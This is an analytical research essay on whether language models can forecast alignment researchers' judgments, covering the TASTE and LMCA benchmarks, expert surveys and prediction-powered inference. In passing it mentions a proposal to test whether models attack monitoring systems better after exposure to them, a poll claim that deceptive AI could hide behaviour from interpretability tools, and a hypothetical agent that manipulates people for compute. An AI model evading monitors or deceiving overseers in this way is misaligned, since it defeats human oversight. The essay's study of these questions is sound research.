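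In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who replied (37%) also said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average. This is a defect in reciprocal scoring, which is supposed to elicit forecasters' own opinions about the question. It would not matter in a panel query, which doesn't ask for those opinions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes extending reciprocal scoring to tasks that resemble conceptual work, such as judging how insightful an explanation is or how much a given question would reveal.

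I expect reciprocal scoring to struggle most with new arguments, because a forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything useful. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information and the team shares what it finds, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. The 10% figure is reasonable for a newspaper article in a foreign language. For a new counterexample to a definition of corrigibility, the chance per person might be nearer 1%, and then the whole team misses it about 61% of the time. With a panel, one can fix this by adding the counterexample to the papers that the twelve members have to read.

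## How well language models predict alignment researchers

Two datasets of expert judgments provide the closest evidence on whether a language model could forecast a panel like the one on shutdown instructability. In one, AI safety researchers score research proposals. In the other, a small group of researchers rate arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Models predict the proposal scores poorly and the argument ratings fairly well.

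### Building the TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals an experienced AI safety researcher scored higher. The proposals are all for empirical work. One would test whether a model that has spent time inside a monitoring system, and has seen details such as its delays, is better at attacking that system than a model that has only read a description of it.

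Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct questions that might have motivated these proposals, then discarded bad questions and added some of their own, ending with 45. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals. Automated grading reduced these to 20, and an AI agent, with some human feedback, picked three, favouring ones that resembled the human-written proposals. After a final polish, each was about 250 words long.

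Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then scored the 135 proposals. Four of them worked on each question, at first alone. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about an hour for every five questions, and revised their scores.

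Before these discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since Baig and colleagues found 49% agreement afterward between researchers who had not talked to each other. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. It was 59% for preferences held with strong confidence before discussion, and 57% when the two partners' earlier scores were averaged. Talking therefore seems to have improved the judgments of people who ended up confident, but the 68% comes from only about sixty comparisons.

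A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. A forecaster needs to know something about the particular researcher to predict judgments that depend on these expectations and weights.

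For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where the same researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. These criteria left 166 pairs, but four proposals appeared often, one of them in 40 pairs. The researchers therefore capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

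*Forecasting Alignment Researchers' Judgments to Answer Conceptual Alignment Questions* estimates human performance by checking how often other researchers' scores implied the same preference as a given researcher's, using only researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the paper draws a score for each proposal separately and compares the two. Excluding ties, agreement was 77%. It was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70% after removing every pair that contained one of the four most common proposals.

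The 77% figure comes from pairs chosen because a researcher had a strong and confident preference, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers agree on ordinary proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences that count as correct answers. The figure measures how often the other researchers' own opinions matched the preference of the colleague who felt strongly, not how well they could predict it. A forecaster who knew that colleague's views might do better.

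### Model accuracy on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models. Each model saw two proposals, the instructions the researchers had received, and a short description of the researchers' backgrounds as a group. It then gave a probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. Baig and colleagues averaged this probability over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original questions. They counted a prediction as correct if the average favoured the proposal that the researcher had scored higher.

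Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Most of the others scored close to 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives a score with a standard error of about five percentage points. If all nineteen models had been guessing independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result could easily be luck.

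Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's accuracy isn't only luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as the model used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where the model scored one proposal at a time. Fable 5 also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, when it could see those questions. That is well above chance, but it is the better of two results from a split made after the fact.

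| Model | All pairs, predicting the researcher | All pairs, giving its own judgment | Different questions, visible | Same question, visible | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 62% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

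The table's first two columns of results approximate a comparison between a surrogate query and a direct one. For the first column, the model had to predict one researcher's taste and ignore its own. For the second, it had to judge which proposal was the stronger research project. Asking for a prediction made no difference to Fable 5's score and lowered Opus 5's by 11 points. The prompt included almost no information about how the researcher differed from the others, which makes this result less surprising.

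A panel query asks about a group, while each correct answer in TASTE is one person's preference. Fable 5's results allow a rough estimate of how well it predicts the group. On the 63 pairs where the majority of the other researchers agreed with the first one, Fable 5 got 64% right. On the 16 pairs where the majority disagreed with the first researcher, Fable 5 still agreed with the first researcher 56% of the time. Scored against the majority of the others, it would have been right on about 47 of the 79 pairs, again 60%. So its modest score doesn't seem to come from correctly predicting the group's view in cases where the first researcher disagreed with the group.

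### Sources of error

Some models changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, with their probabilities moving by up to 25 percentage points on average. Fable 5's moved by about 4 points, no more than when it was given the same prompt twice. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.46), even though the final score averages over both orders.

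Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted the proposals. The researchers were told to judge the ideas themselves, since every proposal answered its question well enough, and the models saw the same instructions. But when both proposals answered the same question, the deciding factor in 42% of the models' explanations was which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of the five models in the table by 17 points on these pairs. There were only 18 such pairs, but the five models scored between 22% and 33%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic error.

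To test which qualities the models valued, Baig and colleagues asked each model, in separate questions, which proposal in a pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. Fable 5's ratings of importance had a correlation of 0.75 with its own preferences but only 0.23 with the researchers'. Its ratings of novelty matched the researchers' preferences better, with a correlation of 0.36, but were only weakly related to its own. The model could apparently identify something the researchers cared about without giving it much weight in its predictions.

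Adding the researchers' scores, rankings and comments from 30 other questions to the prompt helped some models but not others. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41% and Fable 5 stayed about the same. In their explanations, the models often relied on which techniques and settings a researcher seemed to like. One model described a researcher as a conservative scorer who marks down projects that depend heavily on synthetic data, and so predicted that the researcher would prefer the proposal based on real incidents.

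Baig and colleagues consider this a flawed shortcut and left the examples out of the main test because they want to measure general research judgment. For a surrogate query, a researcher's known dislike of synthetic data is still good evidence about how that researcher will vote. But models didn't use this sort of evidence well enough to improve reliably.

### Ratings of arguments

Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), relies on the idea that people can often judge an argument without settling the debate it belongs to. For instance, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite populations is nearly irrelevant to a defence of it that covers only finite ones. Such judgments are easier when the text being criticised makes clear what its author has already considered.

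Another text in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique finds the hidden "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

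Raters give each critique of a position seven scores. Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is supposed to be the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both should lower the confidence of a reader who was certain of the position from 1 to 0.75. Raters also score whether the critique's claims are correct, whether its meaning is clear, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it sticks to a single issue. For the overall score, they start from centrality times strength and adjust for things like insight and errors.

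The rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority. A critique consisting only of the claim that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0. By the same standard, a forecast that most alignment researchers would reject a definition of corrigibility would also get a 0 as an argument against the definition, even if the forecast were accurate.

The September 2025 version of the LMCA dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions and 1,458 ratings, 946 of them from Emery Cooper. By August 2026 it had 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. These totals imply that more than half of the critiques have only one rater. A high score on LMCA therefore mostly measures agreement with Cooper.

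In 2025, Cooper's colleagues agreed with her more than models did. The loss described in the discussion of scoring averages the distances between two sets of ratings. On this loss, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings on the 209 critiques they had both rated. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.208 away on the same critiques. Two other raters were at 0.159 and 0.151 on smaller sets of critiques, and GPT-5 was again above 0.2 on those sets.

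### Ratings before and after discussion

Cooper and colleagues also tested how well a first rating predicts the rating someone gives after hearing from others. They chose 52 critiques at random. Four people rated all of them without seeing each other's scores, and two more rated some. The raters then discussed their disagreements, spending seven or eight hours in meetings and some more time in writing. They were told to change a rating only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed.

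Before discussion, the raters' scores were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average. After discussion, they were between 0.058 and 0.069 away. The best model, GPT-5, was 0.169 away, further than even the least accurate rater was before discussion. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because each rater's own final scores are part of the average.

Much of the improvement may not have required a group. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. She then rechecked most of them before seeing the other people's ratings, and the distance fell to 0.077. She could compare her ratings with some language models' judgments, but felt that these helped much less than looking again. This suggests that asking each researcher on a corrigibility panel to reconsider their answer the next day could be an easy substitute for some of the discussion.

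In the meetings, raters narrowed nearly all their large disagreements to 0.3 or less. Most of these had come from different readings of the text or different standards for how much detail a critique needs. Raters with opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was right could still agree on how strong the critique was, which is encouraging for the idea of rating arguments.

One of the three remaining disagreements was about a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that both are equally unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores for the critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. Cooper and colleagues admit that intuitions like this are closely tied to people's views on the conclusion. Some objections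 to definitions of corrigibility also depend on imagined cases, such as the agent that cures cancer but manipulates people to get more computing power, so raters may well disagree about them too.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the current LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a model with perfect judgment would probably score only about 85.

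*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. ACCoRD checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. DTBench contains questions about decision problems in which someone predicts the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the others 20% each. The highest realistic score on the index is about 91, because the ceiling is 85 for LMCA and 100 for each of the other tests.

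On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6. Its LMCA score must have been at least 56, because the other two tests can contribute at most 40 points together. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start to saturate around August 2027.

These scores predate Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for its next models, mentions that the evaluation organisation METR included LMCA in its preliminary tests of Mythos 5.1. METR found that Mythos 5.1 outperformed public models overall, especially on tasks with clear metrics and objective feedback, both of which conceptual questions lack. Anthropic still considers the model well below its own researchers and engineers at AI research.

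A model's ratings can correlate highly with experts' ratings and still be inaccurate. For example, rating every critique 0.3 too high would not change the correlation. In the 2025 results, most models could partly distinguish better critiques from worse ones, but only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the average score of just over 0.3.

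Opus 5's results also illustrate that the two benchmarks measure different things. It was the best model at judging arguments in August 2026 but did no better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers preferred. However, it scored 62% on TASTE when giving its own judgment, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the contrast may be smaller than it appears.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

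Perhaps models have the relevant ability but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt to improve a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, by training it on LMCA. The model reads a position and a critique and gives a digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. Training shifts those probabilities towards the expert's rating, with partial credit for nearby digits.

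The measure of success was ranking error. For two critiques of the same position, the error is zero if the model puts them in the same order as the expert, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 therefore gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02.

Training reduced this error on unseen critiques in all five data splits and closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076. Training four times as long on that split, with only 262 critiques instead of 343, reduced the error to 0.053.

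Most of the improvement from training was on weak critiques. On one split, the untrained model gave an average rating of 0.72 to the 58 model-written critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or less, and it rated 29% of them 0.9 or above. It rated only 10% of equally weak human-written critiques that highly. After training, it rated none in either group 0.9 or above. The untrained model may have given high ratings to fluent writing even when the argument was poor. Selection may also explain part of the gap, because the dataset's creators deliberately included model-written critiques that other AI judges had misjudged.

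The model might have learned to mark down anything that sounds like a language model. This is a real risk with LMCA because its model-written critiques are mostly weak, while the long ones that the raters wrote themselves are almost always strong. The experimenters tested the trained model on reworded critiques, and it kept its advantage over the untrained version. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with two of the five splits getting worse, but longer training reduced the error on translations to 0.055 on the one split where they tried it. These tests rule out memorised phrasing, but not cues that survive rewording, such as a critique's structure or the kind of objection it makes.

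The ratings used in training came almost entirely from Cooper, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to imitate one careful judge. This is useful for surrogate queries if the panel has already judged a few hundred similar questions. But twelve alignment researchers who each spend four hours on every definition would need a total of 9,600 hours to judge 200 definitions.

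### Predicting individual experts

Cooper may also be easier to imitate than most experts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to reproduce nine experts' scores for business ideas based on patents. Three of the experts were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

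Without any information about the experts, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Training on a few of each expert's scores made almost no difference for the expert who was already easiest to predict, but it raised accuracy for another from 9% to 46%. The model's default standards were close to some people's and far from others'. An average over a panel would hide these differences, and a forecaster could be wrong about the same few members on every question.

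Lin and colleagues also gave the experts a questionnaire about their backgrounds, their criteria and their reasons for particular scores. They used the answers to edit the model, making small targeted changes to its weights. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points, and raised it for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. The experts may also have been rationalising, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring.

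The model was small and old, and the editing method may have worked poorly on longer descriptions, so the result might not hold for current systems. In TASTE, adding the researchers' instructions to the prompt raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. But those instructions set a common standard before scoring began, whereas the questionnaire asked people to describe their own habits afterwards. If Lin and colleagues are right, the twelve researchers' past verdicts on particular definitions would be a safer guide to the corrigibility panel's votes than what they have written about good definitions.

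Lin and colleagues also found that models predicted qualities better when the answer depended on the content of the proposal than when it required outside knowledge or a value judgment. Judgments about whether a definition may permit beneficial manipulation seem to be among the harder ones to predict.

### From proposals and critiques to a panel's verdict

Neither benchmark tests what a surrogate query about a definition would require. The question in TASTE is which of two empirical projects is better, and a researcher can answer it by considering budgets, earlier papers and likely results. Those considerations don't help much in deciding whether corrigibility should be defined in terms of an agent's intentions. LMCA is closer in subject matter, but it rates critiques one at a time and doesn't specify how to combine them.

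A model could predict every expert rating of individual critiques perfectly and still get the panel's verdict wrong, because the verdict also depends on whether the critiques overlap. Suppose experts judge that each of two critiques refutes 40% of the case for a definition. A reader who was fully convinced at first should end with a confidence of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) if the critiques are independent, but 0.6 if they make the same point in different words. The panel would reject the definition in the first case and might accept it in the second.

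The benchmarks may make the task look harder than it is in one respect, because a group can be more predictable than its members. If each of twelve researchers independently has an 80% chance of approving a definition, at least seven of them will approve it 98% of the time. A forecaster who can tell which way opinion leans can then predict the majority's verdict very well without knowing who will dissent. But if each researcher has a 55% chance of approving, a majority approves only 53% of the time, and the panel's verdict is no easier to forecast than one person's. Contested definitions are probably closer to this second case, and they are the ones people would most want forecasts for.

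TASTE also doesn't show whether models' probabilities are calibrated, because a model gets the same score whether it assigns the right proposal a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. To know how far to trust a forecast about the corrigibility panel, a researcher would need Brier scores on questions that a panel has answered.

All of these results come from ordinary language models. The Predictor in the Scientist AI design would learn differently, so it might avoid some of these errors. For example, Baig and colleagues attribute the overemphasis on the motivating question to a bias towards following instructions, and the Predictor isn't supposed to be an instruction-following assistant. But even a perfect reasoner can't work out how much weight a particular researcher gives to novelty without evidence about that researcher, which the Predictor would have only if its dataset included enough of the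 researcher's earlier judgments.

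## Forecasting researchers compared with surveying them

Models still predict researchers' judgments poorly, and the obvious alternative is to ask the researchers. Reports from regular surveys of AI experts show what this costs, how long it takes and who replies. The best-documented example is LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, in which 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts completed at least one survey.

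### Cost and delay

LEAP pays each expert $166.67 for a survey of five or six questions. The median expert takes 44 minutes, which works out to about $227 an hour. Surveying 300 experts on six questions costs about $50,000 in fees, or $8,300 per question. At the same hourly rate, the panel on shutdown instructability, which takes 48 hours of expert time, would cost about $11,000 for one question, excluding the organisers' time.

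Forecasting one more question with a model costs very little. Most of the expense is in the audits that check the forecasts, and twenty audits would cost about $220,000. Asking the panel ten questions directly would cost half that, but asking it a thousand would cost $11 million. The saving applies only to models, since the human forecasters who predicted Elizabeth Van Nostrand's conclusions cost more than asking her.

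Surveys are also slow. The LEAP survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) stayed open from 19 May to 10 June. The previous one, which the institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert in that earlier survey predicted that AI systems would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

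Three weeks is fast for a panel that already exists. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had to recruit theirs for *Expert Survey*. After several weeks of consultation and a pilot, they collected answers on AI safety and security research for about ten weeks. Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons between rounds, take even longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists long time frames and experts dropping out as traditional limitations of the method.

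A survey can take less time if it asks respondents for less thought. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked readers to spend less than five minutes on fifteen statements, or about twenty seconds on each. That is enough time for people to report what they already think about a familiar controversy, but not to assess a new definition of corrigibility.

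### Who answers

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 (about 10%) replied. They note that the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for years the standard reference on what AI researchers expect, had a response rate of only 15%. LEAP pays its experts, but the number completing a survey still fell by 23% between the first and second rounds. It fell by only 4% after that, so the people who stay past the first round seem fairly committed.

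Low response rates distort survey results most when the people who reply think differently from those who don't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and attention into AI risk, made up 14% of the experts LEAP invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents.

Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting. To bring the effective altruists back from 28% to 14%, for example, they count each effective altruist's answer as half an answer and everyone else's as about 1.2. The weights barely changed LEAP's results, but they might matter more on a question about corrigibility, because effective altruists and lab employees have probably thought about it more than economists have, and in different ways. Weighting assumes that the effective altruists who replied think like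 the ones who didn't, which the organisers can't check.

A forecaster can predict answers for every researcher on the list, including those who never answer surveys. Non-response is still a problem, because nobody can score a forecast about a researcher who never replies. A model also has the most information about researchers who publish a lot of opinions, who, like survey respondents, may not be typical.

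Small samples make survey results noisier. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of people. If researchers are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a random sample of twelve gives a standard error of 14 percentage points. This sampling error applies when someone reports the vote of the twelve as the view of the field, but there is none if the twelve are the whole group of interest, as in the panel query.

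To rank 105 research areas, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only the ones they knew. They had to drop 29 areas with too few ratings, and many of the others had only three or four raters. The top-ranked area, on how new capabilities emerge as models grow, had an average importance rating of 5 out of 5 from three people. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional only.

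Asking more people reduces sampling error, but the extra people tend to know less about the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which brings the standard error on a yes-or-no question below one percentage point. But many of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) were unfamiliar with specific AI safety concepts. A poll of thousands on shutdown instructability would mostly measure people's first reactions to an unfamiliar term.

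Specialist panels have the opposite problem, because whoever picks a small group can determine the result. The polls by Brazilek and colleagues also went to 14 researchers, and CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares their answers with the wider community's. CaML works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the researchers averaged +1.2 and the wider community −1.2. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 researchers mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML agreed that the criticism was fair.

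### Wording

The most divisive statement in the polls was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suspects that some of the disagreement was about the word "neglected", because people who agreed tended to mean neglected relative to the moral stakes, while people who disagreed were comparing the field with ordinary opinion.

A Delphi study can catch some of these misunderstandings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds. Experts who had misread a definition could notice this from the other experts' reasons and revise their ratings. Some wording problems remained. The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems, so experts were told to adapt the one for civil rights. Several said their ratings of risks to AI welfare reflected uncertainty about this framing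 more than a view of how important those risks were. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold they use to report the chance of catastrophe.

Forecasting doesn't remove framing effects, because an accurate forecast of a panel's answer includes any bias caused by the question's wording. But organisers can use a forecasting model to test fifty wordings in an afternoon, see which ones change the predicted answer, and fix the question before any expert sees it. This requires a model that reacts to wording roughly as people do, and some models change their predictions just because the order of two proposals is swapped.

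LEAP has had trouble with questions that are themselves surrogate queries. In one, experts forecast which of three scenarios, from slow to rapid AI progress, panelists would say in 2030 best matched the state of AI. The original report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. After a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that nobody had asked for that probability, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Experts with very different views could give that same number. One might be sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", while another might see a 23% chance that all of them will. Anyone who reports a forecast of alignment researchers' judgments could make the same mistake.

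### Reasons and accountability

A survey can also collect reasons. LEAP's experts write an average of 92 words to explain each forecast, and the organisers give prizes for the best explanations. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about the prospects for conscious AI. It asked for probabilities partly because choosing a number makes people reflect and then explain themselves more fully.

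Sometimes a researcher's reason for an answer is more useful than the answer itself. Another of CaML's statements was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which researchers use to inspect a model's internal workings. The wider community mostly agreed, but the 14 researchers averaged only +0.4, with answers spread widely. One of them said this would happen only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AI a lot of control over training. Developers could act on that condition, but even a perfect forecast of the +0.4 average would not have included it.

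The best reason to survey researchers on conceptual questions may be that they can discover new arguments while answering. A researcher who spends four hours on a definition might find a counterexample that nobody has thought of, which everyone can then use. If a model correctly forecasts that the same researcher would reject the definition, the counterexample may remain undiscovered. One could also ask the model for arguments, but somebody would have to judge them on their merits, because a record of accurate forecasts is little evidence that the arguments are good.

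People who answer under their own names may have to defend their answers, but many surveys give up this accountability. Saeri and colleagues kept answers anonymous to reduce conformity and deference to status. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own research areas, because responses were anonymous. LEAP rewards accuracy with proper scoring rules, but only on questions that eventually get an answer. The people who build a forecasting model can be held accountable for how well it predicts opinion, but nobody has to defend the predicted opinion. A claim that 80% of alignment researchers would approve a design also attributes a view to people who never expressed one and may not know it has been attributed to them.

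### When to ask and when to forecast

If there are only a few questions and the experts are willing to answer, it is better to ask the experts than to forecast their answers. The choice between competing definitions of corrigibility is probably one such case. There are only a few serious candidates, the people who work on them are easy to identify, and their objections are at least as useful as their votes.

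Forecasts are more useful when there are too many questions for any panel to answer. Suppose a developer generates 5,000 variants of a definition by changing its conditions one at a time. A model could pick the twenty that experts would be most likely to approve, and the panel could examine those. The panel will probably catch a bad variant that the model includes, but it may never see a good one that the model rejects. The developer should therefore also send the panel a few randomly chosen rejects.

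A forecast also helps when someone needs an answer within hours, for example to decide whether a training run should continue overnight. A company that won't show a confidential, unreleased system to twelve outsiders can still run a model on its own computers, although it then can't check the forecast against their votes. Finally, a forecast can estimate what researchers would conclude under conditions no real panel can meet, such as ten years of reflection.

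An old survey is a cheaper predictor than a language model, but it only works for questions someone has already asked. LEAP asked participants about AI's impact on society by 2040, then repeated the question nine months later, and 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast on its scale of technological importance.

Another option is to ask a few researchers what the rest think. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers were "impressively accurate" at predicting their community's views on how promising different research directions are. For an earlier survey of people working on long-term AI issues, which 44 of about 117 answered, *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* published the questions about six days before the results so that readers could predict the answers. Any survey could do this with almost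 no extra work, and it would build up a record of who forecasts the field well.

### Prediction-powered inference

An organiser can also combine forecasts with a survey. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) give a method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for cases with many predictions but few measurements. Applied to researchers, the method averages the forecasts for many people who haven't been polled, then corrects that average by the forecasts' average error on the people who have.

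Suppose n researchers answer a question, and a model forecasts their answers and those of N others. Let Y_i be the answer of polled researcher i, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let f_i be the model's forecast for that researcher, and g_j its forecast for unpolled researcher j. The estimate of average opinion is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ g_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

If the model is too optimistic by the same amount for everyone, the second term subtracts exactly that amount. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the model is not, provided that the polled and unpolled researchers are random draws from the same population and the model didn't learn from the polled answers. Its variance is

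Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n,

compared with Var(Y)/n for the survey alone. When N is large the first term is small, and the precision depends mostly on how much the model's errors vary from one researcher to the next. Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator.

Take 30 polled researchers and 300 others. Let the answers have a variance of 0.25, which is what an even split between yes and no gives. Let the forecasts have a variance of 0.16 and the errors a variance of 0.09. These are the values for a well-calibrated model that gives half the researchers a 0.9 chance of saying yes and the other half 0.1. The standard errors are

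- survey alone: √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091
- survey and forecasts: √(0.16/300 + 0.09/30) ≈ 0.059

To get a standard error of 0.059 from a survey alone, the organisers would have to poll about 71 researchers.

Suppose 15 of the 30 say yes, while the model's forecasts for the same 30 average 0.60. The forecasts are then too high by 0.10 on average. If the model's forecasts for the other 300 average 0.62, the combined estimate is 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.64. The survey alone gives 0.50, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.68. Both intervals include 0.50, so neither settles whether a majority approves. Someone who treated the 300 forecasts as real answers would report 0.62 with a standard error of 0.023, and would be too confident that a majority approves.

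### Weak predictors

This example optimistically assumes that the forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with the answers. The benefit shrinks quickly as the forecasts get worse. The table keeps the 30 polled and 300 unpolled researchers and changes only the model.

| Forecasts | Variance of errors | Standard error | Equivalent number polled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.8 with answers | 0.09 | 0.059 | 71 |
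| Calibrated, explaining 10% of the variance in answers | 0.225 | 0.087 | 33 |
| The same number for every researcher | 0.25 | 0.091 | 30 |
| Unrelated to answers, but as varied as in the first row | 0.41 | 0.119 | 18 |

In the last row the organisers would have done better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the forecasts. If every forecast is multiplied by a weight λ, the variance is lowest at

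λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

The weight is 0.91 in the worked example. When the forecasts are unrelated to the answers, the weight is zero and the result is the same as the plain survey's. With thirty answers, though, the organisers can estimate the best weight only roughly.

Results from real surveys are closer to the second and third rows than to the first. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. Models trained on survey data improved precision as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would, and language models improved it less. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a consumer dataset and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a political one. The best weight on the model was zero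 for 26 of the 68 consumer questions and 40 of the 133 political ones. Overall, the forecasts reduced the mean squared error by only 3.6% on the consumer dataset and 1.5% on the political one.

Those models are old, but the best current result on alignment researchers isn't encouraging either. If a model guesses yes-or-no answers correctly 60% of the time, about the top score on TASTE, its guesses correlate at about 0.2 with the answers when opinion is evenly split. Adding such guesses to a poll of 30 researchers would make it about as precise as a poll of 31 without them.

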